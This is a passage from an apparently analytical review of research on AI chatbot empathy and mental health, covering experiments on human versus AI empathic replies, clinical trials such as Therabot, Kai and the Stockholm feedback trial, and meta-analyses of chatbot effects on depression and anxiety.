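Unlike most of these experiments, Wenger and colleagues' studies let participants choose whether a human or an AI would reply, and labelled every reply truthfully. In the first two studies, people imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then picked from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a reply from that source and rated it. They did this 20 times. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and GPT-4o wrote the AI ones.

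The third study used better human replies, some from trained crisis responders and others that research staff had rated as highly empathic. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or AI would respond to each. The team then obtained replies to two of them, one from a human and one from AI if the participant had chosen both, and participants rated the replies later. The last two columns of the table show how many points higher AI replies were rated than human ones on a seven-point scale.

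| Study | Participants | Situations | Human chosen | AI's lead in empathy | AI's lead in feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Imagined | 57.1% | 0.89 (single combined score) | — |
| 2 | 196 | Imagined | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Imagined, with selected human replies | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 | Own life | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Wenger and colleagues call this pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox". People preferred human empathy even though they rated AI's replies as more empathic and felt more heard by them. The preference was moderate, since people still chose AI about four times in ten. In the fourth study, 48% of participants chose humans for most of their situations, 26% chose AI for most, and the rest split their choices evenly. The preference also persisted in the first two studies, where participants had up to 20 chances to notice that they liked AI's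 replies more but on average still favoured the human deck.

AI's lead depended heavily on which human replies it was compared with. It was more than 0.8 points over replies from research assistants who had to write 40 each, and about 0.2 over the selected human replies. The ratings are also harder to interpret because participants chose whether to use AI. They may have picked it for problems they thought it would handle well, and the ratings leave out people who never picked it.

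### Judging a reply and feeling heard by it

The separate scores for empathy and feeling heard come from a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a proposed grouping of questions can reproduce the correlations between people's answers. The questions in each group are supposed to share an underlying quality, called a factor.

In the first study, the researchers expected all six questions to measure one quality, but this model fitted the answers poorly until they allowed an extra link between the questions about whether the response was "empathetic" and "compassionate". Those two questions are about the reply itself, whereas most of the others are about its effect on the reader, such as feeling comforted. The team therefore used two factors with three questions each from the second study on. "Empathy" covered whether the reply was empathetic, compassionate and caring, and "feeling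 heard" covered whether it made the reader feel comforted, cared for and validated. This grouping fitted the answers acceptably in all three later studies.

The results give little sign that participants recognised a message as kind but felt no better for it, though the distinction makes sense because people can react that way. AI's lead was almost identical on both factors in every study, and in the first study a single factor with the extra link fitted just as well. As with SENSE-7, the answers may mostly reflect one general impression. Participants also answered straight after reading, when they could easily have meant "this makes me feel comforted" as a compliment to the writer. AI's lead was less reliable for feeling connected to the writer and for finding the reply authentic.

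The team also tested Perry's claim that people value empathy because it takes effort. Participants rated replies higher when they seemed to have taken more effort, and the link was stronger for human replies in the two largest studies. But they thought the AI had put in more effort than the human writers. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or judged effort only from the text.

In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Daryl Cameron, one of the researchers, says that frequent AI users were no more willing than others to choose AI empathy. He also suggests that people might accept clumsier empathy from a close friend. None of the experiments tested this, since the human writers were all strangers to the people they comforted.

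### Live conversations

Chatbots make their best impression in a single message. In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) analysed 155 text conversations, 96 with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and 59 between two people. Participants rated human partners as more empathic than chatbots (5.42 against 4.04 on a seven-point scale). The gap was wider for affective empathy (2.37 against 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4) than for cognitive empathy (2.66 against 2.33). Participants still rated the chatbot conversations higher in quality.

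The label may have contributed, because "Bot:" appeared before the chatbot's messages and the main question asked about "genuine" empathy. But GPT-4o also rated the chatbots lower, without being told which partner was a chatbot, and the messages themselves seem to have differed. On automated versions of the EPITOME scales, the chatbots scored higher on Emotional Reactions (0.52 against 0.32) and much lower on Interpretations (0.07 against 0.31), so they expressed sympathy without showing much understanding.

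This is a limited exception to the usual finding. The participants were discussing news articles, not looking for comfort, and the chatbots had instructions to write no more than two sentences at a time. Raveendhran and Foulk's third experiment is closer to a situation where people want comfort. In it, 448 people described a recent bad encounter and discussed it live with an AI or with another online participant. Those who talked to the AI were less afraid of being judged and reported better wellbeing afterwards.

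Empathic conversation can also be unwelcome when people have come for something else. *The Illusion of Empathy: Why Users Distrust GPT-4 Chatbots for Mental Health Screenings* describes an experiment in which 149 people answered the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questions, either by talking to Elli, a GPT-4 chatbot designed to be empathic, or by filling in a plain form. People trusted Elli less than the form (d = −0.49). Some disliked the artificial empathy and missed a human presence. Strangely, people didn't rate Elli as significantly more empathic than the form. Perhaps it helped that the form didn't simulate empathy, and people screening themselves for depression mainly want to know where their answers go.

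### What people disclose

Feeling understood can lead people to reveal more, which may help them but also puts their privacy at risk. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had experienced empathy from a chatbot. The interviewees described empathy as understanding, resonating with someone's feelings, caring, expressing support and helping. Most thought chatbots could do all of these except resonate and care.

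Interviewees said that a chatbot's detailed understanding and useful advice had led them to share more sensitive information than they otherwise would have, although most of them already believed that a chatbot has no feelings. Warning them that it has none would therefore do little to protect their privacy. One interviewee pointed out that medical laws require health professionals to keep information safe, while nobody knows who sees what a user types into a chatbot.

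These are recollections from a small group of people who had all found a chatbot empathic, so they can't show how much empathy increases disclosure. Cao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. Disclosure might be the most useful part of the conversation for the student if it prepared her to tell a friend, but it might also leave a company with a record of what she said when she was distressed.

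### The words or the belief that someone cares

An empathic reply may comfort people because its words name the feeling, make sense of it and suggest what to do. Perry holds that it comforts them mainly as a sign that someone cares. The evidence for the first explanation is stronger, at least for immediate comfort. Wenger's participants knew when a reply came from AI and still said it made them feel more cared for than the human replies. Cao's interviewees valued being understood by something they thought couldn't care. If comfort depended mainly on believing that someone cares, knowing that a reply came from AI should have removed most of it.

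Experiments with identical texts show that people's beliefs about who or what wrote a reply still make some difference. These beliefs seem to matter most when a reply claims to share feelings or to care, and some people want a human to know their story whatever the human writes back. But beliefs about being judged matter too. Raveendhran and Foulk's participants felt better because they believed nobody was there to think less of them. People who feel ashamed may be drawn to a chatbot partly because no one with feelings is listening.

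A chatbot might lose little by dropping phrases like "this breaks my heart" and focusing on understanding the problem, because the label hardly affects replies that focus on understanding. This prediction comes from brief experiments with strangers. Over months, it could matter more whether anyone cares, because a person who cares may call the next day or notice when the messages stop.

### Why relief is not recovery

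None of these studies shows that anyone recovered. Most participants in Raveendhran and Foulk's first two experiments finished in about nine minutes, and the researchers say they do not know how long the effects last. A bad mood after a snub or a rude remark usually lifts without help, so even if a chatbot ends it an hour sooner, the person may feel no different by the next morning.

Depression involves feeling low often over weeks, so the PHQ-9 questionnaire measures how often someone has had symptoms in the past two weeks. If someone has felt hopeless nearly every day, one calmer evening after talking to a chatbot won't change their answer of "nearly every day" or their score. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but that has to be tested over weeks.

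Relief can also remove the reason to do something that would help more, as when a therapist lets a frightened patient stop an exposure exercise early. In an experiment cited by De Gennaro's team, people with an unmet need for company became less willing to seek out others after talking to a virtual character, but only if the character had been warm and responsive. If a chatbot eases the student's loneliness enough to get her through the evening, she may put off answering her friends for another day.

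## Clinical trials of complete mental health chatbots

To test whether a chatbot does more than briefly improve someone's mood, researchers give it to people for several weeks and compare their symptoms with those of people who did not get it. These trials test whole products, not just sympathetic replies. A user of a typical mental health chatbot also does therapy exercises, gets regular attention, tracks their moods and expects to feel better.

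### Why a gain over a waiting list has no single cause

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* reports that scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire fell by an average of 6.13 points in four weeks among people given Therabot and by 2.63 points among people on a waiting list. The difference of 3.5 points reflects Therabot as a whole, and the table gives two invented ways of dividing it among the chatbot's components.

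| Ingredient (invented shares, in PHQ-9 points) | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy exercises | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Regular attention | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Expecting to improve | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Keeping track of moods | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Expressed empathy | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Both divisions fit the result exactly. A curt Therabot would work almost as well as a warm one if A were true, but would lose more than 40% of its benefit if B were true. The trial measured only the total of five unknown quantities, so its result can't be used to choose between them. Adding up the shares is also a simplification, because someone may do the exercises only because the chatbot is pleasant to talk to.

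Giving the comparison group some of the same ingredients as the chatbot group helps isolate the effects of the rest, because the effects of shared ingredients cancel out when the groups' results are compared. The first trial of Woebot, reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), did this to a small extent by giving its comparison group information to read. Several of the newer trials used waiting lists instead.

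### Therabot and Flourish

Michael Heinz and colleagues published the Therabot trial in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They had trained the chatbot on dialogues that imitated CBT sessions, written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. Of the 210 adults in the trial, 106 got Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it during the first four. The other 104 waited eight weeks for access. On average, users spent about six hours with Therabot and sent 260 messages.

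Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) says the participants were diagnosed with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or an eating disorder. According to Psychiatric News, they reported the symptoms themselves. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* says people in the eating-disorder group were at high risk but did not have an established disorder. It calls for larger trials, ideally with active comparison groups, before anyone claims a clinical benefit.

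Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports the usually quoted falls in symptoms among Therabot users, which are 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders. These falls are measured from the users' own starting scores, and the waiting-list group's depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell 43% as much as theirs. Clinicians also monitored Therabot's replies, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot.

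Flourish, an app for students, had much weaker effects. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how users feel, talks with them briefly and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), Cachia, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to the app or a waiting list for six weeks. Students with the app reported more positive emotion at the end (d = 0.33), slightly less loneliness and a slightly stronger sense of belonging. Depression, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the groups.

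The students had not enrolled as patients, so they may have had little depression to reduce, and they used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, which may not have been much treatment. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that because they compared the app with a waiting list, they cannot rule out effects of general engagement, such as a feeling of being supported. When they asked students what using the app had been like, 22% credited the chatbot with some benefit and 8% credited the activities. However, people are not very good at knowing which part of a programme helped them, and these students saw the chatbot more than any other part. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares in it.

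*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes a trial in which young adults received CBT from an AI, CBT from a peer counsellor, or no treatment. Anxiety fell significantly in both CBT groups (by 3.57 points on the GAD-7 with peer counsellors), but in the main analysis neither group did significantly better than the untreated group.

### Kai and group therapy

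The largest trial comes from Reichman University in Israel. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. After adjustment, Kai's users ended with anxiety scores 2.17 points lower than the therapy group's and 2.15 points lower than the waiting list's. Their depression scores were 1.99 points lower than the waiting list's. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

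The chatbot outperformed human therapists on anxiety, but the scores are less impressive than that suggests. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026), a second paper from the trial, reports these scores and covers 977 students.

| Average score | Start | After 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7), Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
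| Anxiety, group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Anxiety, waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | −0.92 |
| Depression, group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | −0.27 |
| Depression, waiting list | 7.91 | 8.90 | +0.99 |

Students who used Kai improved by less than one point in anxiety on average, and more than half of Kai's advantage arose because the other students' anxiety got worse. The trial ran from April to October 2025, a period of national stress in Israel, and Kai may have protected its users from a similar decline.

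Group therapy reduced anxiety no more than the waiting list did, so Kai outperformed a treatment that was not working for anxiety. With about 20 members in each group, an equal share of a 90-minute session would have given each student about four and a half minutes to talk, whereas Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week in conversations about themselves. Kai was also available at any hour and adapted its exercises to each person. Shoshani and colleagues accept that these differences limit what the comparison can show about causes. The registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), describes a second experiment that compares Kai with individual counselling, which would be a much closer match.

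The group therapy results also show that people can be satisfied with a treatment that does not reduce their symptoms. Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions and 91.1% called them helpful, although their anxiety had risen as much as that of students who got no treatment. Similarly, 92.4% of Kai's users described their conversations as supportive and non-judgmental. The group therapy results suggest that this percentage would have been high whether or not Kai worked.

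Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, is chief psychologist at Kai's maker. In *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026), she says that "Conversation is only one layer" of Kai, alongside mood check-ins, journals, guided exercises and a route to human help in emergencies. By her description, the trial cannot isolate the effect of Kai's warmth. Her team registered the trial on 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began.

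### A therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT

If therapy exercises account for most of the benefit, a chatbot built around them should help more than one that simply talks. Kuta, Novak and colleagues, a Czech and Dutch team, tested this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026). Their therapy chatbot, ChatMind, follows solution-focused therapy, in which client and therapist look for small steps that would improve a situation instead of analysing its causes. The researchers asked 44 people to complete nine sessions with ChatMind over three weeks, and 60 others to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. Another 43 people only filled in questionnaires and were told not to use any chatbot for psychological help.

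PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with no treatment (d = 0.47), and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (d = 0.44). Both differences were statistically significant but smaller than the 3.3 points that the team cites as the smallest change patients would find worthwhile. Therabot's 3.5-point advantage was slightly above that threshold. Neither ChatMind nor ChatGPT had a significant advantage over no treatment on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression questionnaire.

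The two chatbots' effects on PHQ-9 scores differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. A difference this small would be expected if the benefit came from what they share, such as attention, expectation, putting a problem into words and sympathetic replies. However, the confidence interval runs from 0.46 in favour of ChatMind to 0.39 in favour of ChatGPT, so ChatMind's exercises could double the benefit of plain conversation or cancel most of it. A trial of this size might not detect either effect.

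The comparison with untreated people also has problems. About four in ten participants in each group did not complete the final questionnaire. Participants all knew which group they were in, and most viewed AI favourably at the start, so those given a chatbot had reason to expect improvement and those without one may have been disappointed. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Kuta and colleagues suggest that ChatMind was harder to access and that its fixed format may have put people off.

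The team measured neither empathy nor alliance. In other studies, readers found ChatGPT's replies empathic, but we don't know how warm these participants found either chatbot, or whether those who felt most understood improved most. The trial is some evidence against the idea that a chatbot must deliver a recognised therapy to reduce depression scores for a few weeks, but it doesn't show whether empathy produces the reduction instead.

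### Replika and word games

A comparison group can also get an activity that takes as much time as the chatbot but offers no company. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, paid 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either playing word games or chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot designed to be a friend or partner. Both groups had a daily routine, contact with researchers and money, so a difference between them would have suggested that the conversation itself had an effect.

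They found no overall difference in social health, which they measured by asking, for example, whether people felt they belonged in their community and were pleased with what they did with others. Loneliness and relationships did not differ overall either. These results are mildly reassuring for people who worry that chatbots will displace friends, at least for three weeks of moderate use, but disappointing for people who hope that a warm companion will relieve loneliness.

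Students with Flourish did become slightly less lonely than those on the waiting list. Their app encouraged them to contact other people, which may have helped more than talking to Sunnie. Flourish may also have looked more effective because it was compared with a waiting list rather than a pleasant daily game. Replika's users also came from an online panel and were not selected for loneliness or mental illness, so many had little to gain.

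Guingrich and Graziano found more when they compared people within the Replika group. Those who wanted company more at the start tended to attribute more human qualities to Replika, such as consciousness and feelings. People who attributed more of these qualities reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends, but the measure counted harmful and helpful impacts alike. This suggests that effects may be stronger in people who believe that the chatbot cares, but it does not show that they benefit.

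### AI and human feedback in the same treatment

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports on the trial that comes closest to isolating the effect of who provides the help. It divided 263 adults into six groups. Five followed the same nine-week online CBT programme for social anxiety, based on a Swedish self-help book, so different exercises can't explain any differences in their results. Two of these groups got feedback on their homework from AI, two got it from human therapists, and one got none. The sixth group waited for treatment.

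The researchers also varied what they told participants about who wrote their feedback. They told one AI group and one therapist group the truth. They told the other AI group that a human therapist was writing to them, and the other therapist group that their feedback came from AI. Before joining, all participants learned that the study might give them inaccurate information about some aspects of the treatment. Afterwards, the researchers offered to reveal who had really written the feedback, and about one in five participants wanted to know.

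Scores on the Social Phobia Inventory, which runs from 0 to 68, fell from around 40 to about 28 with AI feedback and about 26 with human feedback. Neither who wrote the feedback nor who participants were told had written it made a measurable difference to symptoms, side effects or how strong participants felt their relationship with the writer was. About three-quarters had expected to do better with a human. Some participants who got AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well, and that their therapist had chosen the right profession.

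Earlier experiments had found that people feel less heard when they think a reply comes from AI. The Stockholm result suggests that this may matter little to symptoms when the reply is part of a structured treatment. But the test was weak because the researchers only partly succeeded in changing what participants believed. When asked at the end to guess the author, most participants leaned towards AI, including many who had been writing to a human. Only the group that had a human therapist and had been told so leaned towards a human author on average, and even those participants were unsure.

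The trial was also too small to establish that AI feedback is as good as human feedback. The registration, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), sets a target of 480 people and defines "as good" as no more than 0.3 standard deviations worse. With 263 people in six groups of roughly equal size, about 88 had AI feedback and 88 had human feedback, which gives a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations (1.96 × √(2 ÷ 88)). Weekly measurements narrow this somewhat, but the two-point difference in favour of the therapists could still be chance or a real disadvantage of AI. The lead researcher, Per Carlbring, plans a larger trial to find out which. His team registered the current trial only in April 2026, when recruitment was almost over.

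A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out, and none needed changes. The trial therefore supports using AI to draft feedback, but it did not test a chatbot working alone.

The group that followed the programme without feedback provides the most informative comparison for the question of empathy. If this group improved as much as the others, the encouragement added nothing, and it would hardly matter that AI and therapists were equally good at giving it. According to the registration, the researchers expected feedback to improve results by 0.46 standard deviations. Stockholm University's summary gives scores only for the groups that received feedback.

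### Whether alliance with a chatbot means what it means with a therapist

Heinz, Shoshani and Carlbring each measured how participants felt about their helper and report that chatbots or AI-written feedback scored about as well as people. Heinz's team found that within four weeks, Therabot's users had formed a working alliance with it comparable to that of outpatient psychotherapy patients with their therapists. Students who used Kai rated it as warm and professional as other students rated the psychologists who led their groups.

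The investigators make a serious case that these scores are meaningful. The evidence that alliance matters in human therapy comes mostly from clients' own ratings. If those ratings are good enough to measure an alliance with a therapist, it seems arbitrary to dismiss similar clients' ratings of a chatbot. Heinz and colleagues add that alliance, empathy and shared goals help make psychotherapy work, and that earlier digital treatments lacked them because only generative AI can hold an open-ended conversation.

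Shoshani argues that Kai's users behaved as if the bond were real. They messaged it about three days a week, and 61% were still active in the twelfth week, which she takes as a sign that Kai had become part of their emotional routines rather than a novelty. She also thinks people may find it easier to open up to a chatbot because shame and the fear of burdening others make them hesitate to confide in a person. In her data, students who rated Kai more highly used it more, and those who used it more improved more.

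The link between alliance and symptoms is probably weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives a coefficient of −0.58, which would be twice the size of the correlation in human therapy. But ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) gives −0.58 as the link between use and symptoms, and 0.31 as the link between alliance and use. ReachMD's version is probably right, because it also reports an indirect link of −0.18 between alliance and symptoms, which is the product of the other two coefficients (0.31 × −0.58).

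Another problem is that, according to the registration, Shoshani's team asked students to rate Kai after the three months were over. Feeling better may have led students both to rate Kai highly and to keep using it. The questionnaire had 15 items about warmth, empathy and professionalism, adapted from one for rating counsellors. It measures perceived empathy and competence but not agreement on goals and tasks.

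Scores from older, scripted chatbots are even harder for the investigators to explain. The table shows scores from a standard alliance questionnaire, on which clients' average answers range from 1 to 5. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), some of whom worked for the company that makes Wysa, reported the Wysa scores in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*. The other scores come from *Clinical Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Blended Treatment for Major Depression*, which reports a European trial comparing usual care with a mix of face-to-face and online therapy.

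| Who rated the alliance | Overall | Bond |
|---|---|---|
| Wysa users, within five days of installing it | 3.64 | 3.98 |
| Patients with depression, usual care | 3.41 | 3.78 |
| Patients with depression, face-to-face plus online therapy | 3.97 | 4.19 |

After less than a week with Wysa, a largely scripted program, users reported a stronger alliance with it than patients in usual care reported with the people treating them. The two populations differ, and people who dislike an app tend to delete it before anyone can survey them, which could raise the scores of any chatbot whose makers compare it with figures from ordinary clinics. Campellone (2025) compared generative and rules-based versions of one chatbot over two weeks and concluded that generative AI could maintain users' relationship with the chatbot. This again suggests that the bond had not depended on generative AI.

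Beatty and colleagues found that users formed a strong bond with Wysa, but a small trial did not find that having Wysa improved depression. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* randomly assigned 76 patients waiting for therapy in London to have Wysa or not. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 points without it. Thirty patients dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit, and its participants were not the people whose bond Beatty and colleagues measured. Still, the result is a reason to measure symptoms directly rather than infer improvement from a high alliance score.

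People even report an alliance with software that has no persona. Patients in the European trial rated their alliance with the online treatment platform at 57 on a scale from 12 to 84 (midpoint 48), even though they found it hard to use. Presumably they meant that the platform suited their goals and gave them sensible things to do. Some of a chatbot's alliance score may likewise reflect the quality of the programme more than any sense of being cared for.

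Of the three teams, Carlbring's has the strongest evidence that the scores are comparable. It randomly assigned people to AI or human feedback and asked everyone about the same relationship, so it did not have to rely on figures from another clinic for comparison. However, the human therapists worked under the same restrictions as the AI, sending one or two messages of a few hundred words each week. Equal scores therefore show that AI can match a therapist who only writes. The trial did not test much of what a therapist can do in person to build an alliance, such as noticing a silence or repairing a misunderstanding as it happens.

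If the alliance works as it does in therapy, it should also help predict later improvement. The Stockholm team asked participants about their alliance and social anxiety every week, so it can test whether people who feel closer to the writer of their feedback one week are less anxious the next, and whether this holds for AI feedback as well as human feedback. This analysis would still be correlational, but later improvement could not have caused an earlier alliance rating.

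## Pooled trial results, and links between empathy scores and recovery

Many trials of mental health chatbots are too small to detect a modest effect, so researchers combine their results in meta-analyses. A meta-analysis converts each trial's result into a common unit, such as the SMD, and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise results. A moderator is a feature of the trials, such as the type of chatbot, that is associated with larger or smaller effects.

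### Average effects on symptoms

*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) compares 14 earlier reviews. One of these pooled 32 trials published up to May 2022, with 6,089 participants in total. It defined chatbots broadly. Only half of its trials tested chatbots in the ordinary sense, and the others tested animated characters, virtual reality guides, and avatars that speak for the voices that people with psychosis hear.

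Later reviews are narrower. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) covered people aged about 15 to 39. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) included only text-based chatbots. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included only trials that used the PHQ-9.

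Two reviews cover generative chatbots, which compose their own replies. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a newer *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review of 20 trials. Positive figures in the table favour the chatbots.

| Review | Trials | Outcome | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
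|---|---|---|---|
| The 32-trial analysis | 32 | Depression | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) |
| Feng and colleagues | 26 | Mental distress | 0.35 (0.24 to 0.46) |
| Sohn and colleagues | 38 | Depression | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 | Depression | 0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | Depression, anxiety and other problems | 0.30 (0.004 to 0.59) |
| Review summarised by Yesil | 20 | Depression | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) |

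Most of the averages are close to 0.3. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, that is a difference of 1.5 points. This is less than half of the 3.3 points that one trial team cited as the smallest change patients would find worthwhile.

The agreement between reviews is less reassuring because they share many trials. Ten of the eleven trials in the review by Huang's team are also in the one by Sohn's team. The teams used the same checklist but disagreed about the quality of these trials. Huang's team rated seven trials at low risk of bias and none at high risk. Sohn's team rated 35 of its 39 trials at high risk, which must include at least six of the ten shared ones. They differ mainly because participants know whether they have a chatbot and then score their own symptoms, which Sohn's team counted as a serious problem and Huang's team did not. The stricter judgment seems right for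 assessing whether a pleasant chatbot reduces symptoms, because people who enjoyed using it may report milder symptoms.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison group. In the 32-trial analysis, the effect on depression was 0.48 against waiting lists or assessment alone and 0.20 against active controls. The effect was also short-lived, averaging 0.01 among comparisons with a follow-up of at least 17 weeks.

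Results for anxiety are less consistent. Sohn's team found an effect of 0.28 and Feng's team found 0.37, but *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (2026) reports only 0.03 for anxiety, compared with 0.40 for depression. Tieu and colleagues list a review of people aged 12 to 25 that found a similar gap, with effects of 0.61 for depression and 0.06 for anxiety.

Chatbots appear to help people more when they have more symptoms. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in people recruited without regard to symptoms. They warn that extreme scores tend to move towards the average anyway, but in a randomised trial this should happen in both groups, so it can't easily explain a larger difference between them. A simpler explanation is that people with few symptoms have little room to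 improve. The pattern may help explain why Flourish did not reduce students' depression.

Chatbots can also differ widely in their effects, which an average doesn't show. A 95% prediction interval estimates where the true effect would fall in a new, similar trial. In the review by Huang's team, it runs from −0.58 (favouring the comparison group) to 1.50 (favouring the chatbot). Zhang's team reports an even wider interval, from −0.85 to 1.67. The small average benefit is therefore a poor predictor of how well a particular chatbot will work.

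### Two errors in the depression review

Huang's team reports a P value of 0.01 for the overall effect on depression, in both the abstract and the full text, but this conflicts with the interval. The interval includes zero, which corresponds to a P value above 0.05, in this case about 0.10. The team used a strict method that widens the interval when trials are few and disagree, and the 0.01 may be left over from a less strict one. The text describes the effect as not statistically significant, which matches the interval. The result of the review that Yesil summarises also depends on the method, since its effect of 0.21 stops being significant under the stricter calculation (−0.04 to 0.46).

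A larger problem is the 2017 trial of Woebot, which Huang and colleagues included with an effect of 3.30. If that were true, the average Woebot user would have ended up less depressed than 99.9% of the comparison group after two weeks. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* gives the same trial's effect as about 0.44. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook standard errors for standard deviations. Standard errors are several times smaller, so dividing by them makes an effect look several times larger. When Huang's team left the trial out, the share of variation between results not explained by chance fell from 87% to 60%, and the average still favoured chatbots.

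### Scripted and LLM chatbots

According to Yesil's summary, generative chatbots showed more empathy than rule-based ones. If expressed empathy contributes much to recovery, generative chatbots should also reduce symptoms more.

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared scripted and LLM chatbots using 15 studies. Scripted chatbots had a small, statistically significant effect on depression (0.266, with an interval from 0.020 to 0.512). The effect of LLM chatbots on depression was not significant (0.407, from −0.734 to 1.550). Neither type had a significant effect on anxiety (0.147 for scripted chatbots and 0.711 for LLM chatbots).

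The estimates are too imprecise to rank scripted and LLM chatbots, or to conclude that only the scripted ones work. The LLM estimate is the higher of the two, and its interval contains the whole interval for scripted chatbots. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them could be anywhere from about 1.0 in favour of scripted chatbots to 1.3 in favour of LLM chatbots, and either extreme would be an enormous effect.

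Other reviews also don't settle whether generative chatbots work better than retrieval-based ones, which select from prepared replies. Feng's team calls the effects of retrieval-based chatbots consistent and those of generative ones inconclusive. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference between the two types, though they cite an earlier review in which generative chatbots did better. They had only eight trials of generative chatbots, and two of these were published in 2021 and 2022, before or around the time ChatGPT came out, so "generative" in these reviews doesn't always mean a chatbot that writes like a current LLM.

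Yesil also suggests that simpler rule-based platforms achieve equivalent results, but the evidence doesn't establish this either. Showing that two treatments are equivalent requires confidence intervals narrow enough to rule out any difference that would matter.

All of these comparisons are between trials, which also differ in their participants, length and comparison groups. Randomly assigning people to one chatbot or another within the same trial avoids this problem. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026) pools two such comparisons in university students. Both tested MYLO, a program built to help people think through a problem by asking questions, against a version of ELIZA, a keyword-matching program from 1966. The difference in depression was 0.165 in ELIZA's favour, with an interval from 0.58 in favour of MYLO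 to 0.91 in favour of ELIZA. Two small comparisons can't show that MYLO's questions were useless, but these give no evidence that MYLO reduced depression more than ELIZA did.

One moderator fits the idea that conversation itself helps. Zhang and colleagues found larger effects for chatbots that mainly provided social interaction than for those that helped with specific tasks. This suggests that the exercises may not account for all of the benefit, but the comparison covers only 14 varied trials, and a sociable chatbot need not be an empathic one.

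### Trials of chatbots with and without empathic responses

The most favourable pooled evidence for empathy comes from the 32-trial analysis. Its researchers recorded whether each program supported "emotional and empathic responses". Programs in 18 trials did and those in 14 did not. The table shows the average effect for each group.

| Outcome | With empathic responses | Without | P for the difference |
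|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.008 |
| Generalised anxiety | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Specific anxieties, such as phobias | 1.96 | 0.28 | <0.001 |
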